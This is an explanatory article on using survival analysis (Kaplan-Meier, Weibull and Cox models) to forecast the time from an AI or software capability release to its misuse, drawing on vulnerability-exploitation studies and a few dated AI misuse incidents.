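# Survival models for forecasting the time from AI capability release to misuse

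## What does it mean to model the time until misuse?

On 24 February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software from a programmer's terminal (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using the tool to try to break into about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic judged the group to be Chinese state-sponsored.

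Those dates are about 29 weeks apart. Anyone deciding today whether to release a new model, or how fast to prepare for its abuse, would like to know the corresponding wait for a misuse that has not happened yet. Nobody can know it, but we can estimate the probability that someone will have misused the model within a month, or within a year. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such waiting times. Medical researchers use it for the time from diagnosis to death or relapse, and security researchers have applied it to flaws in software. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a survival model fitted to the time between an AI release and its misuse, so the best available guides are the software work and the few AI cases with known dates.

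In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to get into a system or damage it, an exploit is the code or method that does so, and a patch is the developer's correction. When a flaw becomes public, it usually receives an entry in a shared register called the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system. The entry gives the flaw a standard identifier and a publication date, which is a convenient point to start measuring time. An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor how people use it and cut off their access.

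### The clock and the event

Modelling the time until misuse requires defining when the waiting starts and what ends it. Columbia Public Health's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis*, a methods guide, lists both among the things to settle first. The starting point is called time zero, and here it is normally the public release of a model, feature or technique. That date can be hard to pin down. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced the coding tool as a "limited research preview", so outsiders first got access on 24 February, but most of them probably could not use it that day. The problem is worse for software flaws. Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis*, a tutorial, points out that attackers may have been exploiting a flaw for months before its disclosure, so "days since disclosure" can understate how long the flaw has been dangerous.

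The event is whatever ends the wait. Unless another event is named, it is the first documented misuse, meaning the earliest dated act on record in which a person used the released capability for a harmful purpose. The September espionage campaign does not qualify, because Anthropic had already reported "vibe hacking" operations that summer, in which people directed Claude more closely. If the event is instead a large cyberattack that runs without much human involvement, the September campaign is the first on record, by Anthropic's account. The same developer's tools therefore have two different waits, each correct for the event chosen.

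Another reported lag is the time until comparable capability becomes downloadable. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on when to publish open-weight models, cites observations by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight systems now perform about as well as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. The paper distinguishes this lag from the time an attacker needs to switch to the new model and from the time until an actual attack.

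### Survival and hazard

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the waiting time T is longer than t, meaning that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) estimated a survival function for the time software projects take to fix a published flaw. Half the flaws were fixed within 34 days and a fifth were still unfixed after 150, so S(34) = 0.5 and S(150) = 0.2.

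The hazard h(t) is the rate at which misuse occurs at time t among releases not yet misused. It is based on the probability that misuse first occurs in a short interval just after t, given that it has not occurred before t. Dividing this probability by the length of the interval gives a ratio that approaches h(t) as the interval shrinks. If the hazard is 0.1 per month, roughly one in ten of the releases still free of misuse will be misused in the coming month.

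Either function determines the other:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral adds up the hazard from time zero to t. The exponential appears because a release must get through each short step in turn, so the chances of surviving the steps multiply. A step of length Δ leaves a fraction 1 − hΔ of the cases without misuse, and as the steps get shorter, the product of these fractions approaches the exponential of minus the summed hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release faces a hazard of 0.1 per month for three months and 0.02 per month afterwards. Over a year the hazard sums to 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48, so the release has a probability of exp(−0.48), or about 62 percent, of going the year without a documented misuse.

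### Waits that have not ended

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June 2026 (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and in the cyber cases the company found no malicious activity on Fable. On that evidence, the time from release to first cyber misuse was at least about twelve weeks. This waiting time is right-censored, meaning that observation ended before the event had occurred, so we know only a lower bound.

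Whether the event has occurred also depends on what counts as misuse. The same report mentions one exception, a case of illicit distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor) that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, Mythos being Anthropic's name for its most capable tier. If that model was Fable and distillation counts as misuse, the event has already occurred. Anthropic also temporarily suspended access to Fable after launch, so the calendar time since launch overstates how long would-be misusers had access to it.

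It is tempting to set unfinished cases aside and average the rest. This is wrong, and wrong in a predictable direction. A case with a short wait has usually finished by the time anyone counts, while a case with a long wait often has not, so the average throws out the long waits and keeps the short ones. Security Decision Science makes the point that dropping unfinished cases "makes everything look faster than it is". The figures from Przymus and colleagues need some care for a similar reason: they kept only fixes that arrived within 365 days of publication, so their median of 34 days describes flaws that somebody fixed within a year. (A data set that admits a case only once its event has happened suffers from right truncation, a related distortion.)

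The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which *Deep Survival Analysis* (2016) traces to a 1958 paper by Kaplan and Meier. It counts each case for exactly as long as the case was observed. Each time an event occurs, the method divides the number of cases that remain event-free by the number that were event-free and still under observation just before. It then multiplies these fractions together from the start.

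This can be done by hand with five invented releases. People misused three of them, after 1, 3 and 6 months. Observation of the other two ended after 4 and 12 months, with no misuse seen.

| Month | Releases still waiting | What happens | Fraction getting through | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | misuse | 4/5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | misuse | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | observation ends | no change | 0.6 |
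| 6 | 2 | misuse | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 1 | observation ends | no change | 0.3 |

The median wait is 6 months, the first time at which the curve is at 0.5 or below. The average of the three completed waits is only 3.3 months. Counting the two unfinished waits as if they had ended at 4 and 12 months raises the average to 5.2 months, which is still too low because 4 and 12 months are the minimum lengths of those waits.

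The release that drops out at month 4 does not lower the curve, since nobody had misused it by then. In effect, its one-fifth of the total passes to the two releases still under watch, a tenth each, so the misuse at month 6 lowers the curve by 0.3, while each earlier one lowered it by 0.2. The method is valid only if the lost release had the same prospects of misuse as the others. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, gives the counterexample of patients who leave a trial because the drug is poisoning them. An AI monitoring team that stopped watching the releases it considered harmless would create the same problem. The method also needs corrections for dates known only to within a range (interval censoring) and for releases that nobody will ever misuse (the never-event share).

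Five cases are also very few, so a single one can change the results. If someone had misused the fourth release at month 5, just after observation of it stopped, the median would have been 5 months and the curve would have ended at 0.2. The curve gives no estimate beyond month 12, when the last release leaves the data.

### From a curve to a forecast

A forecast usually has to go further than the data, and for that it needs an assumption about the shape of the hazard. The simplest is that the hazard never changes. This gives the exponential distribution:

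S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here λ is the constant hazard. Under this formula, a release that has gone two years without misuse is as likely to be misused in the next month as one that came out yesterday. The estimate of λ is the number of misuses divided by the total time the releases were observed. The five invented releases had 3 misuses in 26 release-months, or 0.115 per month, which implies a median of 6.0 months, in agreement with the Kaplan-Meier estimate. It also implies that 6 percent of such releases would still be free of misuse after two years, but no observation supports that figure, which comes entirely from assuming a constant hazard.

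The Weibull distribution relaxes the assumption by one notch:

h(t) = (k/b) × (t/b)^(k−1), so that S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k)

The scale b stretches or compresses the whole curve in time, and the shape k determines whether the hazard rises or falls over time. When k = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. The hazard falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. A falling hazard would fit if people try to abuse a model the week it appears and lose interest if they fail. A rising hazard would fit if misuse has to wait for somebody to build tools around the model. Which pattern AI releases follow is an empirical question, and the two patterns give very different forecasts. If b is 10 months and k = 0.5, people misuse 27 percent of releases within the first month, but 24 percent have still not been misused at month 20. With k = 2, those figures are 1 percent and 2 percent.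 Clark and colleagues show a log-normal curve for hazards that rise and then fall.

So far every release has faced the same curve. The Cox model, which dates from 1972, lets the hazard depend on covariates, the measured features of a case:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

The first factor, h₀(t), is the baseline hazard, which a case faces when all its covariates are zero. It can take any shape over time. The second factor scales the baseline up or down. If X₁ is 1 for open-weight models and 0 for closed ones, exp(β₁) is the hazard ratio between an open-weight release and a closed one that is otherwise alike. A ratio of 2 would mean that, if neither had yet been misused, the open-weight release was twice as likely as the closed one to be misused at any given moment.

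A hazard ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of outcomes or waiting times. Clark and colleagues describe a trial of 164 lung cancer patients who received radiotherapy with or without chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 0.58, meaning that at any point, a patient on the combined treatment who had not yet relapsed had a 42 percent lower risk of relapse. But the combined treatment reduced the share who relapsed only from 81 to 69 percent, and it raised the median time to relapse from 232 to 402 days. The effect of doubling the hazard also depends on the model: it halves the median waiting time under an exponential, while under a Weibull it cuts the median to a quarter of its original value when k = 0.5 and to about 71 percent when k = 2.

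The model also assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout follow-up. Columbia Public Health calls this the proportional hazards assumption and urges analysts to test it. The assumption could fail with AI if, for example, a safety filter prevented nearly all misuse for two months and then made no difference once a way around it spread.

The Cox model can estimate hazard ratios without specifying the baseline hazard, so it is good at ranking releases by risk but gives little information about dates on its own. A forecast such as "a 40 percent chance by March" also requires a baseline, and extending that baseline beyond the observed period requires a formula such as the Weibull. *Copula-Based Deep Survival Models for Dependent Censoring* (2023) combines the two approaches by multiplying a Weibull baseline hazard by the exponential of a function of the covariates.

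### Whether, when and how much

People who ask for a forecast of misuse may want to know any of several things, one of which is whether it will happen at all. Without a deadline, a prediction that it will happen can never be proven wrong, so in practice the question becomes whether misuse will happen by a given date. The probability that it will happen by time t is 1 − S(t), where S(t) is the survival function. For the five invented releases, this probability is 70 percent by month 6.

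Forecasting when misuse will happen requires the whole survival curve, not just the probability of misuse by a single date. Both Weibull examples give a 63 percent chance of misuse within ten months, but the median wait is 4.8 months with the falling hazard and 8.3 months with the rising one. This difference matters to a developer that needs six months to finish a safeguard, because misuse is more likely than not to come before then if the hazard is falling.

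A model of the time until the first misuse event does not predict how much misuse there will be, which requires a model of counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for example, tracks monthly levels of deepfake incidents, much as an epidemiologist tracks a disease. It finds a long quiet period, then a shift in March 2022 to a higher level that persisted for 43 months, during which no single month qualified as an outbreak.

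The time until the first misuse does not show how much misuse will follow, and the volume can change within days. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, gained an "edit image" button in late December 2025, and by 3 January Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, was reporting a deluge of complaints. A survival model would count this as one event after a very short wait. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the later images were sexualized images of women. They reported that interest exploded when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The waiting time to the first misuse would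 have been the same without that post. The volume fell after 8 January, when X restricted image creation to paying users.

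## How long does it take for a disclosed software flaw to be attacked?

As far as anyone knows, attackers never exploit most disclosed flaws. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v6* (2020) found signs of exploitation for 473 of the more than 18,000 CVEs published in 2019, or under 3 percent. Attackers may have exploited some of the others since then. For flaws that are attacked, published figures for the typical wait range from a day or two to about ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers timed.

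### The dates in the life of a flaw

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) set out an early model of a flaw's life cycle and used three case studies to show that systems stay open to attack long after a fix exists. Later versions of the model mark roughly the same dates: when a programmer introduces the flaw, somebody discovers it, the public hears of it, the developer releases a patch, and users install it. The first attack can come at almost any point once the flawed software is in use.

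Frei, May and colleagues (2006), in *Large-Scale Vulnerability Analysis*, used more than 80,000 security advisories to work out when flaws were discovered, disclosed, exploited and patched. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, summarise related work by Frei that used three public exploit archives to study flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007. An exploit existed on the day of disclosure for 15 percent of the flaws, and 94 percent of exploits appeared within 30 days after disclosure. Both percentages cover only flaws with a published exploit, and many archived exploits are demonstrations that no criminal ever used.

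An exploit can also be published long after the first attack. Bilge and Dumitras studied 18 flaws that attackers used before disclosure, and public databases gave an exploit date for only four of them. All four dates fell within a day of disclosure, by which time attackers had been using exploits for 8 to 30 months.

### Attacks before disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras found those 18 flaws by searching old download records. The security firm Symantec had logged the programs downloaded on 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share the data. The log covered both harmless and malicious files, including malicious ones that nobody recognised at the time. Once analysts had linked a file to a particular flaw, the researchers could search the log for the file's first appearance. If the file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack, which is an attack that uses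 a flaw the public does not yet know about. Eleven of the 18 flaws were not previously known as zero-days.

This study measures the time from the first download to disclosure, when attackers could exploit a flaw before it was publicly known. This period ranged from 19 days to 30 months, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. These figures are lower bounds. The download records begin in February 2008, and the 30-month attack first appears in that month, so it may well have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years, partly because it could not detect attacks that came through websites.

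For 15 of the 18 flaws, attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the monitored computers before disclosure. The number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 afterwards, so most attacks came after disclosure even though the first came before it.

### The wait after disclosure

There are more data on the period after disclosure, but less agreement. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) and *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Lidestri and Rowe, 2022) timed the publication of exploit code. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) covers flaws used by advanced persistent threats, the skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) collected the earliest dated evidence of attack from public catalogues and reports. Bilge and Dumitras also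 timed flaws that attackers began using only after disclosure.

| Study | Flaws behind the figure | Event | Time from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder and colleagues | 3,164 with public exploit code, out of 75,807 | exploit code published | median 2 days, mean 91 days |
| Lidestri and Rowe | 322 in operating systems | exploit code published | median 1 day; middle half from 24 days before to 7 days after |
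| Bilge and Dumitras | disclosed 2008–2011 and attacked later | malicious file seen on a real computer | 42 percent within 30 days |
| *Software Updates Strategies* | used in known campaigns | first known campaign | about 40 percent before publication, 27 percent in the month after |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 2,389 with evidence of attack dated after disclosure | earliest dated evidence of attack | median 298 days; middle half from 28 to 1,317 days |

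In the figures from Householder and colleagues, half the exploits appeared within two days but the mean wait was 91 days, so the slower half must have taken about 180 days on average. Neither number describes a typical flaw very well, because the median doesn't reflect the long tail and few exploits appear around the mean.

Their study also has the advantage of including all 75,807 CVEs, not just those with exploits. Only 4.1 percent had public exploit code within a year, so the survival function for the whole population is about 0.96 after 365 days. It never gets near 0.5, so a newly published flaw has no median wait. The well-known two-day figure applies to the 4 percent of flaws for which someone published an exploit.

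The 298-day figure from Bonhomme and Dulaunoy has the opposite problem. For 2,401 of the 3,756 flaws with a dated attack, the date comes from a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (a KEV catalogue), whose keepers add a flaw after somebody has seen it under attack. Only 875 dates come from first-hand observation, nearly all of them by decoy computers called honeypots. Catalogue keepers also add old cases in bulk. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, for example, entered 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day it opened its list. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy left such batches out of their medians, but an ordinary listing can still come long after the first attack, so their figure is best read as the time until an attack enters the public record.

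Even for the same event, the measured time depends on the source of the dates. Among flaws with evidence of attack, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days from disclosure to the first public exploit, while Householder and colleagues found 2 days. Part of the gap arises because Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded every exploit dated on or before the day of disclosure.

A sample of only attacked flaws is also right-truncated, because it does not yet include recent flaws that will be attacked later. This makes the waits for recent flaws look shorter even if attackers have not become faster, which complicates any claim that exploitation has sped up.

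### Flaws that stay secret

The clearest early use of survival analysis in this field concerns the time before a flaw is disclosed. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied how long flaws that a private group had found in secret would stay unknown to the public. The group, which RAND calls BUSBY, provided data on 207 exploits covering 2002 to 2016. The question matters to governments that hoard such flaws, because if outsiders soon find the same ones, keeping them secret leaves everybody exposed for little gain.

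Time zero is the day BUSBY's researchers found the flaw. The event is public discovery, which happens when somebody else finds the flaw and it becomes known through a security patch or sometimes just a post on a mailing list. This definition does not depend on whether the flaw was attacked. Flaws that were still secret when the data ended, on 1 March 2016, are right-censored.

Ablon and Bogart could use 127 of the 207 exploits. The Kaplan-Meier curve for these gives a median life of 5.07 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than 1.51 years, and three quarters lasted no more than 9.53. The mean is the whole area under the survival curve, but the curve stopped before reaching zero because so many flaws were still alive. Ablon and Bogart therefore extended it with a formula. Exponential, Weibull and log-normal curves all fitted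 reasonably well, and they chose the exponential because the hazard looked roughly constant. This gave a life expectancy of 6.9 years, with an interval from 5.39 to 8.84.

An exponential distribution with a mean of 6.9 years has a constant hazard of about 0.145 per year. Under this distribution, a quarter of exploits would die within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three quarters within 9.6. The last two figures are close to the observed values, but the first is half a year too long, so real exploits died somewhat faster at the start than the exponential predicts.

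The study's other well-known result is that outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a stockpile after a year. Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who regularly checks the stockpile and throws out any flaws that have become public. The median share thrown out was 5.76 percent with yearly checks and 0.87 percent with checks every 90 days. If the owner never threw anything out, 40 percent of the stockpile would be public after 14 years.

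A constant hazard of 0.145 means that about 13.5 percent of living exploits die each year, more than twice the rediscovery rate of 5.76 percent. One reason for the gap is that the stockpile included flaws outside the survival analysis, such as those whose status nobody could establish. Another is that the rediscovery rate is a median over years that varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Shorter intervals make the median more misleading. With 30-day intervals it is zero, because no exploits died in most months. The survival curve is therefore a better source for a hazard than the rediscovery rate.

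The data have considerable limits. Ablon and Bogart asked several sources for data, but only BUSBY provided any. They think BUSBY's stock of exploits resembles what a sophisticated state might hold, but they warn against applying the results to other kinds of collections. BUSBY also withheld an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. Some flaws counted as secret may be known to others who haven't disclosed them, in which case their true lives are shorter.

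The selection of the 127 exploits probably biases the estimate in the other direction. Ablon and Bogart left out 21 exploits whose flaws had disappeared when developers rewrote the code, without anybody noticing a security problem. Survival models treat this as a competing event, and researchers told them that most exploits end this way. They also left out flaws in products that no longer receive patches. All of these flaws had spent time undiscovered, and leaving out that time makes public discovery look faster than it was. With so few public discoveries in the data, they found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted a long life.

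By contrast, once BUSBY had found a flaw, its developers took a median of only 22 days to build a working exploit, though the slowest took 955.

### A hazard that falls

BUSBY's secret flaws faced a fairly steady risk of discovery. After disclosure the pattern looks different: attacks bunch in the first days and weeks and then thin out over years. This is plausible, since an announcement tells every attacker about the flaw at the same moment, while nothing in particular draws attention to a secret one. A Weibull curve with a shape k below 1 has this form. Its hazard at two different ages differs by a factor that depends only on k, so for day 90 and day 1:

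h(90) / h(1) = 90^(k−1)

At k = 0.5 the ratio is 1/√90, or about 0.105, so a flaw that has gone 90 days without an attack faces roughly a tenth of the hazard it faced on the first day.

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, use this curve to help organisations decide what to patch first. They start from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day how likely every published CVE is to be exploited in the next 30 days. They reduce that probability according to how well the organisation's defences work, and use Bayesian methods to update their estimate of the defences' effectiveness as test results come in. They then convert the result into a daily hazard. EPSS sets the level of the curve, and k sets how fast the hazard falls as the flaw gets older.

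To estimate k, Shaffer and Voicu took 1,362 flaws from CISA's catalogue and measured the time from each flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database to its listing in the catalogue. This gave k = 0.605. They had first excluded 131 flaws with a wait of zero as zero-days, and including them lowered k to 0.514. They recommend trying values from 0.5 to 0.7, for which the hazard on day 90 is between a tenth and a quarter of the hazard on day 1.

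Two models can give the same forecast for the first month and very different forecasts for the year. Suppose both give a flaw a 10 percent chance of being attacked in its first 30 days. With a constant hazard, a flaw that is still unattacked has the same 10 percent chance in each later 30-day period, and the chance over the first year is 72 percent. With k = 0.5, the chance for a still-unattacked flaw falls to 4.3 percent in the second 30 days and 2.8 percent between days 90 and 120, and the chance over the first year is only 31 percent.

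Some older evidence suggests a similar decline. In *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000) studied incidents that involved three exploits and had been reported to CERT, a coordination centre for computer security. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* summarises their result as the total number of incidents growing roughly with the square root of time, which means that the rate of new incidents fell roughly with one over the square root of time. A Weibull hazard with k = 0.5 declines in the same way. But Browne and colleagues counted repeated attacks with the same exploit rather than measuring the time to the first one, and I would not be surprised if the match were a coincidence.

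Shaffer and Voicu's value of k is uncertain, because a listing date shows only that the first attack came no later than that day. They expect the true decline in hazard to be steeper than their fit. But the bulk entries could make the fitted decline too steep. A flaw from 2015 that CISA added on the catalogue's opening day is recorded as a six-year wait, even if attackers used it within a week. Such cases lengthen the tail, which lowers the fitted k. The evidence for a falling hazard is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value of k.

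The average hazard across a pool of flaws can fall even if no single flaw becomes safer with age. Suppose a pool contains 100 flaws, of which 50 are attractive to attackers and have a constant hazard of 0.5 per month, and 50 are unattractive and have a constant hazard of 0.02. The average hazard starts at 0.26. After six months, attackers have used nearly all the attractive flaws, so the average hazard among the flaws not yet attacked is about 0.05, although each flaw's own hazard is unchanged. In real data, the fall probably reflects both this sorting and a true decline in individual hazards, as users install patches and attackers move on to newer targets.

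Whether the hazard rises or falls can also depend on when the clock starts. Lidestri and Rowe fitted Weibull curves to data on operating-system flaws, though they measured the time to a patch, not to an attack. Counting from the release of the flawed software, they found a shape parameter k of 1.26, so the hazard of a patch rose as the software aged. For the 3,161 flaws patched only after disclosure, they counted from disclosure and found a k of 0.70, so the hazard fell. The two samples differ, and the second excludes flaws that were never patched. The disclosure fit is also only approximate, with a median of 25 days compared with 18 in the data.

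### Methods that carry over

A study of AI misuse can use the same methods without using any of the numbers. It needs a cohort fixed in advance, such as every model released by certain developers in a given year, including the models that nobody misuses. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of software flaws, counts a flaw towards a 90-day result, for example, only if all 90 days had passed before the data ended on 28 October 2026. This rule makes old and new cases comparable but discards the newest ones, which a Kaplan-Meier estimate can keep as censored cases.

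The events that start and stop the clock must be defined just as explicitly. The same study separates public exploit code, which measures the supply of attack technology, from exploitation, which measures its use. For AI, the corresponding distinction is between publishing a way around a model's safeguards and using it to do harm. Published exploits and actual attacks are easy to mix up. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one of their data collectors had recorded the publication of exploits as attacks, and this error accounted for 40 percent of the attack dates in their first measurement.

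Since the waits are so skewed, medians and quartiles are more informative than means. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report waits before and after disclosure separately, because an average over both mixes two populations, and the negative waits cancel the positive ones. If most releases in the cohort never have any documented misuse, there will be no median wait, as with CVEs, and the share misused within 30, 90 or 365 days will be more useful.

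## Has the time to exploitation really collapsed?

Two widely quoted series show attackers exploiting software flaws sooner after disclosure, and eventually before it. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the mean time to exploit at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at 5 days for 2023, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the firm's estimate for 2025 as minus 7 days. The website Zero Day Clock tracks a similar gap, and its *Independent Reproducibility Guide* lists a steeper fall, from a median of 771 days for flaws numbered in 2018 to zero for those numbered in 2025.

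Much of the fall in the Clock's time to exploitation, and an unknown part of the fall in Mandiant's, probably comes from how the data were gathered. Studies that follow every flaw for the same length of time find little change since 2022. If attackers had sped up as much as the Clock and Mandiant figures suggest, older waiting times would be of little use for forecasting.

The Mandiant figures below are the ones that xm4ch1ne (2026), in *The find-fix asymmetry*, compiled from the firm's reports.

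| Year | Mandiant: mean days from patch to attack | Clock: median days from CVE publication | Clock: flaws in sample | Clock: attacked by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 (with 2019) | 771 | 273 | 19% |
| 2019 | 63 (with 2018) | 485 | 295 | 22% |
| 2020 | 44 | 231 | 359 | 23% |
| 2021 | 32 (with 2022) | 68 | 486 | 31% |
| 2022 | 32 (with 2021) | 68 | 450 | 34% |
| 2023 | 5 | 5.3 | 505 | 42% |
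| 2024 | −1 | 0.5 | 620 | 48% |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) | 0.0 | 483 | 54% |

### Mandiant's average

Mandiant measures time to exploitation from the release of a patch to the first observed attack, so an attack before the patch has a negative time. It calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before the patch and an n-day if they first used it afterwards. Of the 138 exploited flaws in its data for 2023, 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a Google forum post by matthewnichols (2024).

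The mean time to exploitation across zero-days and n-days can fall without attackers getting any faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers always exploit zero-days 20 days before the patch and n-days 40 days after it. A sample with equal numbers of each has a mean of 10 days, but if zero-days make up 70 percent of the sample, the mean is minus 2. The real zero-day share did rise, from 62 percent in 2021 and 2022 to 70 percent in 2023, according to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* suggests that better detection of zero-days may be one reason for the rise, but it also reports that attackers were exploiting n-days sooner, so the change in mix probably doesn't explain all of the fall in the mean.

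A few extreme cases can also change the mean a lot. According to prog.world, Mandiant left 15 flaws with unusually long waits out of its 2023 average, and including them raises the mean from 5 days to 47. Kutscher reads the 2025 mean of minus 7 days as a sign that exploitation routinely starts before a patch exists. That may well be true, but the zero-day share is better evidence for it. A negative mean is weak evidence because a single flaw first exploited two years before its patch would outweigh twenty first exploited a month after theirs.

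Mandiant's dates are uncertain too. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that its analysts called their figures conservative, because victims and vendors rarely publish the date of a first attack and may give only a month or a quarter. The true times are therefore probably shorter than the reported ones in every year, so this bias alone would not create a trend.

### How the Clock works

The Zero Day Clock starts from CVEs listed as exploited by CISA or by VulnCheck, a security firm with a larger list. For each one, it subtracts the publication date in the US National Vulnerability Database from the earliest accepted date of exploitation. It then takes the median for each year, using the year in the CVE number. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* attributes 74 percent of the exploitation dates to VulnCheck and 7 percent to CISA. The remaining 19 percent are dates on which somebody published exploit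 code, used for flaws from before 2022 that lack an attack date. The sample leaves out about 98.5 percent of CVEs because nobody has confirmed an attack on them.

In February 2026, Zero Day Clock described a method that set negative times to zero before taking the median. This changes the median only if more than half the times are negative, in which case it raises the median to zero. A median of zero therefore shows only that at least half the sampled flaws had an exploitation date no later than their publication date.

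The same description fits an exponential decline to the yearly medians:

TTE(year) = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018))

TTE is the time to exploit, a is the fitted median for 2018, and b sets how fast the curve falls. The fitted values of a and b minimise the sum of the squared errors. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), which argues that AI has overtaken the EU's product security rules, cites the fit's R² of 0.98 and its projection of a one-day median by 2028. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. Despite the high R², the Clock's own median for 2024 was already half a day, shorter than the projection for 2028.

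The high R² comes almost entirely from the early years. Fitting the formula to the medians in the table gives a ≈ 794 days and b ≈ 0.625, with an R² of 0.985. The fitted curve gives 35 days for 2023, 19 for 2024 and 10 for 2025, but the recorded medians were 5.3, 0.5 and 0. Errors of this size barely affect R² because the 2018 and 2019 medians are in the hundreds of days. They matter more for a forecast of the coming years, which depends on this part of the curve, where the fit is worst.

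### Why recent flaws look fast

The Clock's sample is right-truncated because it includes only flaws that attackers have already exploited. This truncation has a large effect even when attackers behave the same way every year.

Suppose that the true wait is exponential with a mean of 12 months for every flaw that attackers will ever use. If analysts follow a group of flaws for c months and average only the completed waits, the expected result is:

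average completed wait = 12 − c / (e^(c/12) − 1)

The second term is the amount by which truncation lowers the average. It is close to zero when the follow-up is long. When the follow-up is very short, the average approaches c/2, because the observed attacks are spread almost evenly over that period.

| Follow-up since disclosure | Attacks that have already happened | Average completed wait |
|---|---|---|
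| 60 months | 99% | 11.6 months |
| 12 months | 63% | 5.0 months |
| 6 months | 39% | 2.8 months |

An analyst who plotted these groups by year of disclosure would see the average wait drop by three quarters, even though nothing had changed. The Clock's cohorts have also been observed for different lengths of time. When an automated audit checked the figures in May 2026, the 2018 flaws had been public for more than seven years, and the 2025 flaws for 4 to 16 months. Zero Day Clock lists incomplete follow-up among its limitations and warns that it biases recent values downwards.

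Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* describes a chart that shows the effect most plainly. No flaw from 2026 remains unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24 percent of those from 2025. The chart is called a survival curve, but it includes only flaws that attackers have already exploited. Such a curve has to reach zero at the longest time to exploitation seen so far, and early in a year that time can't be long for that year's flaws. A Kaplan-Meier curve would also include flaws not yet exploited, and it would have stayed close to 1 because attackers exploit so few CVEs.

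### Equal follow-up

One remedy is to choose a window of w days and calculate:

share attacked within w days = flaws attacked within w days of disclosure / all flaws disclosed

Both counts use only flaws disclosed at least w days before the end of the data, and the denominator includes flaws that nobody has attacked. In the example above, 39 percent of each cohort is attacked within six months, so the false collapse disappears. If attackers only ever use one disclosed flaw in twenty, about 2 percent of all disclosed flaws in each cohort are attacked within six months.

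In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) grouped exploited flaws by when their CVE was published and counted those that reached VulnCheck's catalogue within 31 days. There were roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. CVE publications grew by 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, so a smaller share of new flaws was exploited quickly. Late evidence may still raise the 2026 count, but only a large increase would suggest anything like a collapse in the time to exploitation.

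*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November study of AI in vulnerability research, measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing in CISA's catalogue. The median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, CISA listed between 24 and 30 percent of the flaws on or before the day of the record. Neither measure showed a trend. The study counted only flaws listed within 90 days, and for 2026 it included only records published by mid-July. These limits make the years comparable, but the 90-day limit also explains why the median is so short and excludes flaws that attackers exploited later.

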